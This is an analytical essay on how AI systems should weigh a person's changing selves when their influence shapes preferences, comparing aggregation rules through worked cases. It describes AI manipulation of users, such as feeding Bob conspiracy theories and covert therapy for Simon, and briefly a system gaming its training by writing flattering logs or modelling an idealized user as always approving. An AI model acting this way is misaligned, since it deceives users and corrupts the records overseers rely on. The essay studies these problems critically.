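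Conspiracist Bob also needs a weight of only 0.35 for the AI to convert him, because he and natural Bob have the same scores as the two Dianas. With equal weights, the AI converts him. But a designer could give energized Diana a weight of 0.5 and conspiracist Bob a weight of 0.1, and the AI would then nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. The unanimity rule can't produce this pair of results, which the designer gets by deciding which Bob to trust. If the designer gives one self all the weight, the weighted sum becomes privileged reward.

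Defenders of the unanimity rule may find weights hard to avoid. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show that if an AI acting for several people can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of those people's expected utilities. Policies that meet ParetoUD are Pareto optimal, so an AI that follows one acts as if it had weights. If the default is no nudges, the trainer's inaction is consistent with any weight for energized Diana up to about 0.35. If the default is four nudges in ten steps, the only consistent weight is exactly 11/31, at which every number of nudges gives the same weighted sum. Nobody has to know these weights to apply the unanimity rule, but changing the default can change them.

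### Why the scores need a common scale

The threshold of 0.35 depends on the units of Diana's scores. Dividing all of energized Diana's scores by ten changes none of her preferences, but each nudge then gives her only 20 points. Nudging now wins when

20w > 110(1 − w),

which requires w to be above about 0.85. With equal weights, the trainer nudges on the original scale and does nothing on the new one. A weight of 0.5 therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how one of tired Diana's points compares with one of energized Diana's.

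The usual argument for adding utilities does not provide this comparison. It rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Pitis (2023) states in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Suppose the preferences of each self and of the AI satisfy the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and the AI is indifferent between two options whenever every self is. Then the AI's evaluation must be a weighted sum of the selves' evaluations, plus a constant, but the theorem does not determine the weights.

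In *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, Kulkarni and Neth set out what an equally weighted sum assumes by adapting an older theorem to groups whose members' preferences change. One of the theorem's conditions is that the group's ranking must stay the same if someone adds a different constant to each member's scores or multiplies everyone's scores by the same positive number. Adding 1,000 to all of tired Diana's scores leaves the threshold at 0.35, but multiplying only her scores moves it. The sum therefore requires the selves' scores to have comparable units but not a common zero.

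Another condition, anonymity, is that exchanging the members' scores doesn't change the ranking. This makes the weights equal, so a designer who wants to trust natural Bob more than conspiracist Bob has to give up anonymity.

A designer could try to create a common scale by setting each self's best option at 1 and worst at 0. If the only options are to nudge or do nothing, a nudge lowers tired Diana's score by 1 and raises energized Diana's by 1, so the threshold is 0.5. The threshold would be 0.5 for any two selves who disagreed about two options, even if one cared far more than the other.

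The threshold would also change with the list of options. Suppose the trainer could enter Diana for a marathon, which tired Diana scores at −1,000 and energized Diana at 100, the same as a nudge. Tired Diana's scores now span 1,010 points, and a nudge lowers her score by only 110. The threshold drops to about 0.10, although nobody plans to enter her for the marathon. This violates another of Kulkarni and Neth's conditions, that the ranking of two options should depend only on those options' scores.

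Comparing Diana's selves may be easier than comparing strangers. She has often been tired and often energized, and she can remember both. But the state she is in when she makes the comparison may affect her answer. Carroll and colleagues note that both kinds of comparison are disputed, and they try to stay neutral about comparisons between one person's selves.

### Weights that follow the selves an AI creates

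The calculations for Diana used a fixed list of selves, each of whom scored the whole policy. A designer could get very different results by counting only the selves who would exist under each policy and having each one score the period it lives through.

In the earlier example, Pettigrew gives parenthood 10 and the child-free life 9, but as a parent he would give them 2 and 1. With a fixed list of selves and equal weights, parenthood averages 6 and the child-free life averages 5, so he should become a parent. If we count only the selves who would exist under each option, parenthood still averages 6, because he scores it at 10 now and 2 later. But the child-free life averages 9, because he keeps his present values and still scores it at 9, so he should stay child-free. This method counts the drop in how much he values his life, which the unanimity rule leaves out, and it would count Charlie's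 anxiety for the same reason.

The same method is dangerous when an AI controls which selves exist. In the example that Carroll and colleagues use against real-time reward, a person's original self gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence, while the changed self gives 25 and 20. Under fixed weights that add up to 1, each step of influence lowers the total by 5, whatever the weights are, so the AI leaves the person alone. Now suppose the AI adds up the scores of whichever self is present over ten steps. Leaving the original self alone earns 50. Influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns

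0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185.

The AI chooses influence, although each self, scoring all ten steps, gives that policy 45 points less than inaction.

Counting only the selves who exist requires a common zero as well as common units, because it compares how well off different selves are. If we subtract 20 from all the changed self's scores, that self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, just as the original does. Its preferences and units stay the same, but the AI no longer has a reason to create it.

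Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect the two selves' agreement. Kulkarni and Neth are more willing to let an AI choose an option that everyone currently likes less than another, if it is likely to lead to much higher scores later. They disagree with the computer scientists David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia, who hold that an organization should not choose an option if all its members prefer another. Kulkarni and Neth's view is convincing where people dislike only the next step. Everyone in a family may prefer a holiday to mending the roof, but still want the roof mended once they think about next winter. In the example with two selves, however, both have considered all ten steps and still prefer inaction.

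Carroll and colleagues add that Parkes and Procaccia's approach can start with actions that everyone dislikes if those actions make people's preferences more alike, which would make it easier to satisfy everyone later.

Weighting selves by how long they last has a similar flaw. The trainer controls how long each Diana lasts, so its policy sets the weights used to judge that policy. If it nudges constantly, energized Diana has nearly all the weight and approves of the nudging. If it never nudges, tired Diana has all the weight and approves of not being nudged.

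A fixed list avoids this but, like the unanimity rule, counts selves who may never exist. Those selves have less power than they would under the unanimity rule, though. If natural Bob gives a good newspaper 5 points and conspiracist Bob gives it −20, the conspiracist can block it only if he has more than a fifth of the weight.

### Rules between a veto and a sum

One alternative to both a veto and a plain sum is a cap on losses, under which a policy passes if no self expects to end up more than a set amount below the default. A cap of zero is the unanimity rule. A cap of 110 points lets the trainer nudge Diana once, and a cap of 330 allows three nudges. The designer also has to say what period the cap covers, since one nudge a week is a very different programme from one a year.

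A cap works best when small losses stay small. With a cap of 110, an AI could show Bob one day of conspiracy theories. In the original example, he returns to his natural state if the AI then leaves him alone. If a single day converted him permanently instead, natural Bob's total would still fall by only 110, because his scores cover what the AI does and not what he becomes, so the cap would allow the AI to make that change.

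Other rules come from economics and decision theory. Maximin chooses the policy whose worst-off self has the highest total. Minimax regret compares each self's total with the best total that self could have had, and chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Nash bargaining considers only policies that leave no self worse off than the default, and chooses the one with the largest product of the selves' gains over the default.

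The table shows how many times each rule would have the trainer nudge Diana over ten steps, when the default is never to nudge. It covers only whole numbers of nudges.

| Rule | Nudges, original scores | Nudges, energized Diana's scores divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 10 | 0 |
| Equally weighted sum with losses capped at 110 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximin | 4 | 1 |
| Minimax regret | 7 | 1 |
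| Nash bargaining | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimity rule | 0 | 0 |

On the original scores, maximin, which makes the lower of the two selves' scores as high as possible, gives four nudges. Tired Diana then has −340 and energized Diana has −200, whereas three nudges would leave energized Diana with −400 and five would leave tired Diana with −450. Minimizing the larger of the two selves' shortfalls from their best totals gives seven nudges, which leave tired Diana 770 points short and energized Diana 600 short.

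These compromises seem sensible for Diana, who might well be happy to exercise on four days out of ten. But Bob has the same scores, so maximin would also show him conspiracy theories on four days out of ten, and minimax regret would do so on seven.

Maximin also gives a different result when applied to gains over the default instead of totals. Every nudge leaves tired Diana below the default, while inaction leaves nobody below it. Maximin would therefore rule out every nudge, and tired Diana would have her veto back.

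Researchers have used minimax regret for AI systems that are unsure which of several reward functions is correct. Only one is correct in that setting, so limiting the worst regret protects against relying on the wrong one. Diana's case is different because both of her selves are real and the AI knows what each wants. Carroll and colleagues expect minimax regret to cause problems when selves change, because it compares one self's regret with another's, and the scales for measuring regret can always be set so that the comparison favours manipulation.

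Nash bargaining doesn't have this problem. If we multiply one self's gains by ten, every product becomes ten times larger, so the same policy still has the largest one. Nash bargaining also gives a way to choose among several efficient policies, which ParetoUD does not. Suppose the trainer can do one errand, worth 120 points to tired Diana and nothing to energized Diana, and can also nudge Diana with probability p. Their gains are 120 − 110p and 200p. Every value of p from 0 to 1 meets ParetoUD. The product of the gains is largest when p is about 0.55, which gives tired Diana 60 points and energized Diana 109. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later work could use social choice rules in this way to divide the gains over inaction fairly.

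However, Nash bargaining keeps every self's veto and measures every gain from the default. It can divide the benefits of an agreement, but when Diana's selves want opposite things and have nothing to trade, it leaves her on the couch. It also doesn't stop the trainer from using the errand as leverage.

Majority voting needs no common scale either, because it ignores how much each self cares. That can be a serious fault, because three selves out of five could impose a plan that slightly benefits them and is disastrous for the other two. A majority rule also requires someone to decide how many selves there are. Diana's two selves are tied, but if the designer divides tired Diana into a sleepy self, a sore self and a bored self, the nudges lose by three votes to one.

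An AI's abilities can affect the count too. If it knows six ways to turn Bob into six slightly different conspiracists, they can outvote natural Bob. Requiring four fifths of the votes would not protect him, since they have six out of seven. A sum with equal weights has the same weakness. A designer can avoid it by dividing a single weight among the conspiracists, but then has to decide which selves belong together.

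### Plans that fall apart when the weights change

Suppose that on Sunday evening Diana weighs her tired and energized selves equally, and the trainer plans a nudge for Monday morning. On Monday she is tired, and she gives 0.8 of the weight to her current self. That leaves 0.2 for her energized self, which is below the threshold, so the trainer cancels the nudge. That evening she weighs the two selves equally again, and the trainer plans a nudge for Tuesday, which it will also cancel.

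Carroll and colleagues point out that, under Pettigrew's theory, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans if people reassess them at every decision.

Pitis shows that a similar failure can occur when the weights never change. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. Each day of delay halves the value of play and multiplies the value of work by 0.9. Here are the values of four plans.

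| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent will face the same choice with the same values, so it will put off work again. It will always play, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. When an agent combines interests that discount the future at different rates, no sum with weights that ignore the past will always keep its plans consistent. The solution is for the agent to remember what it has done and reduce each interest's weight at that interest's own discount rate. After a day of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work falls to 0.9. Playing for one more day and then working is now worth

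(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 2.7) = 2.68,

while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. So the agent starts work.

An AI may stick to such a plan more easily than a person because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, it can commit itself to a course of action as long as the person using it can't switch it off. The trainer could adopt the weights Diana chose on Sunday and keep them all week. But her choice on Sunday would then govern every other day. She may want that for a week of exercise. After thirty years, though, an AI would still be using weights chosen by someone she no longer resembles.

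Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the AI's new weights blend those carried forward with those that reflect current preferences. A number η (eta) between 0 and 1 sets how much the past counts. In one example, the agent gradually stops wanting constant play and comes to value an occasional day off.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
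| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With η at 0.9, the first self loses only about 3 percent of the best value it could have had, and the later selves eventually get their days off. This result is attractive when preferences change by themselves, but less so when the AI is changing them. If an AI had turned Bob into a conspiracist, historical discounting would gradually transfer control to the conspiracist, just as it does to the agent who wants a day off.

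Differences in belief are another reason for weights to change. Critch and Russell imagine two people whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each gives a whole cake 30 points, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. One is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and the other is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20 points. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 27 points, so both prefer this bet. To carry it out, the robot has to give more weight to the person whose prediction came true. Critch and Russell show that Pareto-optimal policies generally shift the weights in this way when the people an AI serves have different beliefs.

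A designer could apply the same idea to one person's selves. Suppose tired Diana predicts that exercise will leave her exhausted, and energized Diana predicts that it will make her feel better. If energized Diana keeps being right, the designer would give that self more weight. Conspiracist Bob would lose weight whenever he made a false prediction based on his theories, although many conspiracy theories yield few predictions that anyone could check. A self's accuracy is also little evidence about its values, so this method need not reduce the weight of Walter's prejudice. The designer would have this reason to shift the weights only if the selves were asked to judge policies by their own forecasts, which the DR-MDP does not do.

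### Whether anyone can choose the weights

Pettigrew's theory is partly an answer to L. A. Paul's argument about transformative experiences. Carroll and colleagues report that Paul was not convinced when she reviewed the book in 2022. Her original argument also applies to a weighted sum, since someone deciding whether to have a child would have to include the unknown utilities of the parent they would become.

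Pettigrew can reply that people make decisions under uncertainty all the time. They can consider several parents they might turn into, estimate how likely each one is, and average the results. An AI with data on thousands of parents might make these estimates better than any individual could. This is a good reply if the only difficulty is a lack of information, but a weaker one if, as Paul thinks, a person must know what an experience is like before they can put a value on it.

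The weights a person gives their earlier and later selves may also change. In 2006 the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that a big decision can alter the basis on which a person judges whether it was rational. A child-free person may give the parent they would become a weight of 0.2, then give their child-free self almost no weight after becoming a parent. A designer could average the two sets of weights, but would need further weights to calculate the average. Under Pettigrew's revised test, each self uses its own weights, which avoids this problem. But both selves must agree, so either can still block the change.

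Carroll and colleagues also doubt that designers can separate a person's weights from their utilities. Natural Bob may already have taken the conspiracist's happiness into account when he scored conspiracy theories at −100. Suppose his own horror is worth −120, and he adds 20 because he gives one fifth of a point for each of the 100 points the conspiracist would enjoy. If the designer now gives natural Bob a weight of 0.7 and the conspiracist 0.3, the total for a day of conspiracy theories is

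0.7 × (−120 + 20) + 0.3 × 100 = −40.

The conspiracist's 100 points enter the sum twice, adding 30 through his own weight and 14 through natural Bob's sympathy. Without the double counting, the total would be −54.

Pettigrew's distinction implies that the designer should collect natural Bob's local utilities, without his concern for other selves. These would be hard to ask for, because Bob would have to say how much he minds becoming a conspiracist while ignoring how happy that conspiracist would be. Separating his local utilities from his concern for other selves would be even harder if a system inferred his scores from his behaviour.

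With weights, a self can also gain influence by exaggerating. If tired Diana claimed that each nudge cost her 400 points instead of 110, energized Diana would need two thirds of the weight to outvote her. This can happen even if nobody lies, because a system that learns scores from people's reactions may record larger numbers when they are upset, and so give those moments more influence than the designer intended.

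Carroll and colleagues briefly considered combining a person's selves with standard social choice rules, including maximin, Nash bargaining and the utilitarian sum. Their preliminary impression was that these rules might not lead to better influence than the eight objectives they had already compared. They give no details, so this is weak evidence. It is plausible, though, because none of these rules can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's by their scores. A designer could separate the two cases by weighting each self according to how it came about. Conspiracist Bob would then get very little weight, because he exists only if the AI feeds Bob conspiracy theories.

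## The remedies compared on the same cases

A designer who gives conspiracist Bob little weight because an AI created him is combining two remedies, since the weight depends on how the change came about. Applying each remedy alone to the same people shows what it can do.

### Five people under four rules

Four of the five people appeared earlier. An AI could show Bob conspiracy theories, nudge tired Diana to exercise, enrol Joan in the statistics course whose success rate she underestimates, or get Walter to the dinners that would end his prejudice. The fifth, Simon, is depressed and has turned down therapy because he is sure that nothing will help. His AI assistant could work therapy exercises into their ordinary conversations without telling him, and he would recover and be glad of it. Suppose that, relative to inaction, Simon now scores this plan at −30 and would score it at +60 after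 recovering.

The table shows whether each rule lets the AI go ahead, and under what assumption. The unanimity column uses UD, with inaction as the default. The last column gives the share of the weight the later self would need if both selves' points were comparable.

| Person | Unanimity rule | Idealized self | Process approval | Weighted aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | No, if the default leaves him alone | No, if correct beliefs would end the conspiracist's taste for the content | No, if natural Bob sets the standards | Yes, if conspiracist Bob has more than 0.35 |
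| Diana | No, if the default contains no nudges | Yes, if a rested Diana does the judging | Yes, if she agreed to nudges in advance and that still holds when she is tired | Yes, if energized Diana has more than 0.35 |
| Joan | No, if she scores the course by her own forecast | Yes, if the success rate is all she has wrong | Yes, if she agrees to look at the figures and they persuade her | Yes, if informed Joan has more than 0.60 |
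| Simon | No, if his depressed self counts | Yes, if his hopelessness is a mistake | No, if he has not agreed to hidden therapy | Yes, if recovered Simon has more than 0.33 |
| Walter | No, if his prejudiced self counts | Yes, if idealizing him changes his sympathies as well as his beliefs | No, if he refuses both the dinners and any talk about them | Yes, if tolerant Walter has more than 0.38 |

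With equal weights, the AI converts Bob, nudges Diana, treats Simon against his will and changes Walter, but it keeps Joan off the course. Yet Joan needs the least interference of the five, since one correct figure would persuade her. Her total is −18 now but would be +12 if she were informed, so her wrong forecast is being counted as if it were a strong preference. A designer could avoid this by forecasting the results for her, but that already uses part of the idealized-self remedy.

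The unanimity rule blocks all five changes. It protects Bob completely, but it treats Joan's arithmetic mistake and Simon's illness as equally strong reasons against change.

### Why no formula can separate Bob from Diana

Each remedy needs further assumptions because Bob's and Diana's cases have matching scores and, as Carroll and colleagues point out, in both cases acting produces the second self and doing nothing brings back the first.

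Without the names, the two models are identical, so any rule that uses only this description must give the same answer for both.

This also holds for rules that nobody has invented yet. Randomizing the rule won't help, because a rule that nudges Diana with probability 0.7 will convert Bob with the same probability.

The argument shows that the two cases must get the same answer, but not that they deserve different answers, which Carroll and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument. A defender of the unanimity rule can therefore accept the result and leave both people alone. But the defender must then also leave alone everyone else with the same scores, which could include a lonely widower who dreads every invitation but is delighted once he is out of the house.

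One could object that the two cases match only because the model omits facts that matter. Conspiracist Bob believes false things, and Diana may have bought the trainer because she wanted someone to nudge her.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but reply that it would be very hard to get everything relevant from people, especially as scores. If someone asked conspiracist Bob why he likes the content, he would say it is true, and a system that learned from his clicks would record only that he wants more. The researchers think a system could easily learn the same scores for two situations that people judge in opposite ways. They add that this could happen even if it learned each self's true scores, particularly if nobody assumes different selves' scores are comparable.

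The reply is convincing about people's reasons but less so about plain facts. A company knows whether Diana bought the trainer, and it can check whether its system told Bob something false. But recording that Bob's belief is false protects him only if the rule gives less weight to approval based on false beliefs. The objection is therefore right that something is missing, but the rule needs a standard for judging changes as well as more data.

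A designer could specify the right answers by hand for two toy cases. Carroll and colleagues point out that this would not work for a social media feed, where any post may move someone towards or away from a hobby, a holiday destination or a political party. The designer needs a general rule that covers cases nobody has thought of.

### What breaks the tie, and who supplies it

Using an idealized self to settle the disagreement between earlier and later selves requires a standard of good judgement, which somebody has to set. Pettigrew gives the example of a person who pays £140 a month into a pension and whom the government could nudge into paying £200. They care so little about their retired self that they would rather keep the money. Their idealized self would welcome the nudge only if idealizing them means removing this attitude as irrational.

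Pettigrew would nearly always use the person's own idea of rationality. He makes an exception for someone who holds theirs only because a supposed expert misreported the arguments. Using the person's own idea stops the developer from choosing the standard, but it also lets Simon insist that his hopelessness is simply realistic. If the developer sets the standard, a pension company can decide that rational customers save more.

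Process approval relies on a record of how the change happened, and the developer usually keeps that record. The developer could hide a broad consent clause in its terms of service, log flattery as encouragement, or cite good user ratings as proof that nothing went wrong.

A good rating from a user is poor evidence that an AI has not distorted their beliefs, value judgements or actions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might do this, and found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users had also sent messages the AI wrote for them and then regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". These users had not necessarily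 given good ratings, so the study does not show approval turning into regret, but it does give an auditor a reason to read the record as well as the ratings.

Weighted aggregation needs a ranking of selves. Pettigrew thinks people must give some weight to each of their selves, except those whose values they find morally abhorrent. Someone who now thinks eating meat is wrong may ignore a past self who valued it. Tolerant Walter could use this principle to ignore his prejudiced self. But prejudiced Walter may find his tolerant self's values just as abhorrent, so the principle favours whichever Walter is deciding.

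If the developer decides for them, it is judging Walter's morals, and it may have money at stake. A company that profits from long sessions has a reason to give the most weight to the self who enjoys them. Pettigrew objects when governments, or anyone else with great power over a person's life, shape goals the person has not yet set. He compares this to compulsory party propaganda in schools. The comparison also fits an assistant that talks to millions of people every day.

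An AI could exploit all three remedies even if its developer didn't intend it to. If training rewards a system whenever its model of the idealized Joan approves, the system may learn to model her as approving of everything. If the system writes its own log, training may favour flattering logs. Pettigrew suggests estimating people's weights from what they say and have chosen, and an assistant can influence both.

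### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether wrongly changing a person is worse than wrongly leaving them as they are. Suppose an AI meets someone with Bob's and Diana's scores and thinks the change would be good with probability p. Let C be the loss from wrongly changing the person and L the loss from wrongly leaving them alone. Acting has the lower expected loss when

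p > C / (C + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the AI should act when p is above 0.5. If wrongly changing someone is nine times as bad as the other mistake, p has to be above 0.9. When two selves disagree, the unanimity rule forbids acting however high p is.

There are good reasons to make C large. The developer is responsible for what its system does, the changed person may not want to change back, and a mistake in one system can affect millions of people. But L can be large too, since Simon may lose years to depression, or his life, if nobody treats him. Carroll and colleagues end with the trade-off that designers can either add value cautiously and risk favouring inaction, or decide which influence is acceptable and risk causing harm. The ratio of C to L surely differs between a reminder to exercise and a new view of the world, which is a reason not to use one rule for both.

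Calculating C and L assumes that one self's loss can be compared with another's, so anyone who denies this has to give up the calculation as well as the weights. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining several people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Pettigrew says the theorem does not apply to his weighted sum because he assumes that utilities measure how strongly each self prefers an option. But Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of preferences does not avoid the impossibility unless those strengths are also comparable between people.

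A rough comparison between selves is often enough. With equal weights, nudging Diana remains worthwhile as long as one point for energized Diana is worth more than 0.55 points for tired Diana. A sceptic must claim that Diana, who has been both tired and energized, cannot tell even roughly whether this is true. That claim seems too strong for a decision about exercise, though it may be right for someone comparing life with and without a child.

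The positions also differ on whether a designer can be neutral about which changes are good. Under the argument about Bob and Diana, the designer can be neutral in one way, by treating them alike. But the designer must choose whether to act on both or leave both alone, and that choice favours some selves over others.

Sharma and colleagues try to be neutral in another way. They hold that each person has to discover their own values, so an AI may disempower users by substituting its judgement for theirs, even with good intentions. In Walter's case, this position protects his prejudice if the prejudice really expresses his values. Many people would accept that result, but it depends on the value judgement that living by one's own values is worth more than having better ones.

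Pettigrew's remarks on morality suggest a narrower claim, which limits who may improve Walter without denying that he would be better for it. Pettigrew observes that supporters of nudging do not usually propose to nudge people out of infidelity or lying to friends, because they don't think such conduct is the government's business. Where it is, he thinks the government should use laws instead. By the same reasoning, the law could forbid Walter to discriminate against his neighbours, while his assistant did not try to change his opinion of them.

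### Combining the rules

Process conditions and a cap on losses work better together than either does alone. Suppose the process conditions require the AI to be truthful and open and to use only methods the person has accepted, and the cap forbids leaving any self more than 110 points below the default. The cap alone would allow one day of conspiracy theories for Bob, the whole course of dinners for Walter (a loss of 50 points for his present self), and hidden therapy for Simon (a loss of 30). The process conditions block all three. But by themselves they would let the trainer nudge Diana at every step once she had agreed to nudges. Adding the cap limits the trainer to one nudge. With both in place, Joan gets her course if she looks at the figures and finds them persuasive.

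This combination separates Bob from Diana using facts that an auditor could check. The cap still has a weakness, because 110 of Diana's points may not mean the same as 110 of Bob's. A designer could instead set the cap in countable units, such as nudges per week, hours or money.

Joining two tests in this way can only make a rule stricter, so it does not help Simon. An assistant could help him without overruling him by waiting until he is well and asking what he would want next time. He could then sign something like the self-binding directives that some people with bipolar disorder favour, and process approval would cover his next episode. For the current episode, a person who has legal authority and must answer for the decision seems a better judge than an assistant acting in secret.

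A designer could also vary the rule with the stakes. Kanwal and Tran argue that safeguards should grow with a system's influence, so a system with slight, passing effects needs fewer than a persistent, personal one. For a recipe suggestion or a reminder, the AI could weigh the selves roughly and accept some mistakes. For a year of lessons or training, it would need agreement to the methods and a cap on losses. For changes that are hard to undo, such as joining a religious order, it would also need approval from the selves before and after the change.

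Such a scheme needs two precautions. It has to classify the whole course of influence rather than each step. Otherwise, a news app could lead a reader through five outlooks, with each step falling under the rule for small changes. It also needs a strict test of reversibility. Conspiracist Bob reverts in the model as soon as the AI stops, but he would never ask it to stop. A change is safely reversible only if it fades without the AI's help or the changed person would still be willing to undo it.

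Failing to act can have irreversible effects too. A child who gets no help with reading at six cannot get that year back, and a strict rule for irreversible changes would make that loss more likely. The designer should therefore ask what would be hard to undo if the change is allowed and if it is blocked. Where both mistakes would be serious and permanent, no version of the rule is cautious, and people who can examine the case closely should decide it.

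### A study that could tell the rules apart

How much good these rules block and how much harm they let through is partly a question of fact, but researchers rarely ask the same people what they think before, during and after a change.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes close. In the study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative. Each participant discussed four acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint of a nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below.

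| Condition | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts lasted, although the further movement after the conversation was not statistically significant. The researchers report checks that rule out extreme ratings drifting back by chance, which would look much like persuasion because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, which suggests they did not notice the persuasion. The researchers did not ask participants whether they would have agreed to the change beforehand or whether they approved of it afterwards.

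A study that could tell the rules apart would add those questions and vary the method of influence as well as its target. Volunteers would agree that an assistant might try to influence them over three months on something modest, such as exercise, taste in music or a local planning dispute. The researchers would randomly assign them to an assistant that used honest argument and practice, to one that used flattery and one-sided evidence towards the same goal, or to no assistant. The first two groups would be a mild version of Diana and Bob, with similar changes produced in different ways.

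Beforehand, participants would say whether they wanted the change, which methods they accepted, and how much their later selves' views should count. They would answer again after reading the relevant facts, and these second answers would roughly stand in for those of an idealized self. During the three months, they would say whether they approved so far and wanted to continue. At the end, the researchers would question them twice, before and after revealing what the assistant had done. Pettigrew points out that someone can be glad of a choice and still object to the nudge towards it, so the researchers should ask about the result and the influence separately.

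Some of the changes would be noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preference, which an AI should follow, from instability in people's answers. The group without an assistant would show how much answers drift on their own. Asking a question can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly form their preferences while responding to questions. The researchers could check for this by skipping the first interview for a random half of each group.

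The last interview should come months later. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models only temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns, whereas the shifts that Teng and colleagues measured lasted at least two weeks.

Each rule would give a verdict on each participant's change, which the researchers could then compare with what that participant thought at the end.

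| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Most people who objected at first still object at the end | A veto for the earlier self costs little |
| Most early objectors approve, even after learning what the assistant did | A veto blocks many changes that people come to value |
| Reading the facts beforehand predicts who approves at the end | A modest idealized self is a useful guide |
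| Approval is equally high after flattery and argument, until people learn the method | Approval needs a record of the process behind it |
| The weights people state beforehand fail to predict their later judgements | Designers should not rely on stated weights |

The study would have to be much larger than the one in Hong Kong. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 45 percent approval among early objectors, the researchers would need about 170 objectors in each group. If one volunteer in four objected at first, each group would need about 680 people.

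Even then, the comparison would treat the final self's judgment as decisive, and natural Bob would dispute that. The researchers could reduce this problem by also recording results that the earlier and later selves both care about, such as sleep or exam marks. Recruitment would be a harder problem. Simon and Walter would probably decline to spend three months with an assistant that might change them, so the study would provide the least evidence about the people whose refusals are most in dispute.
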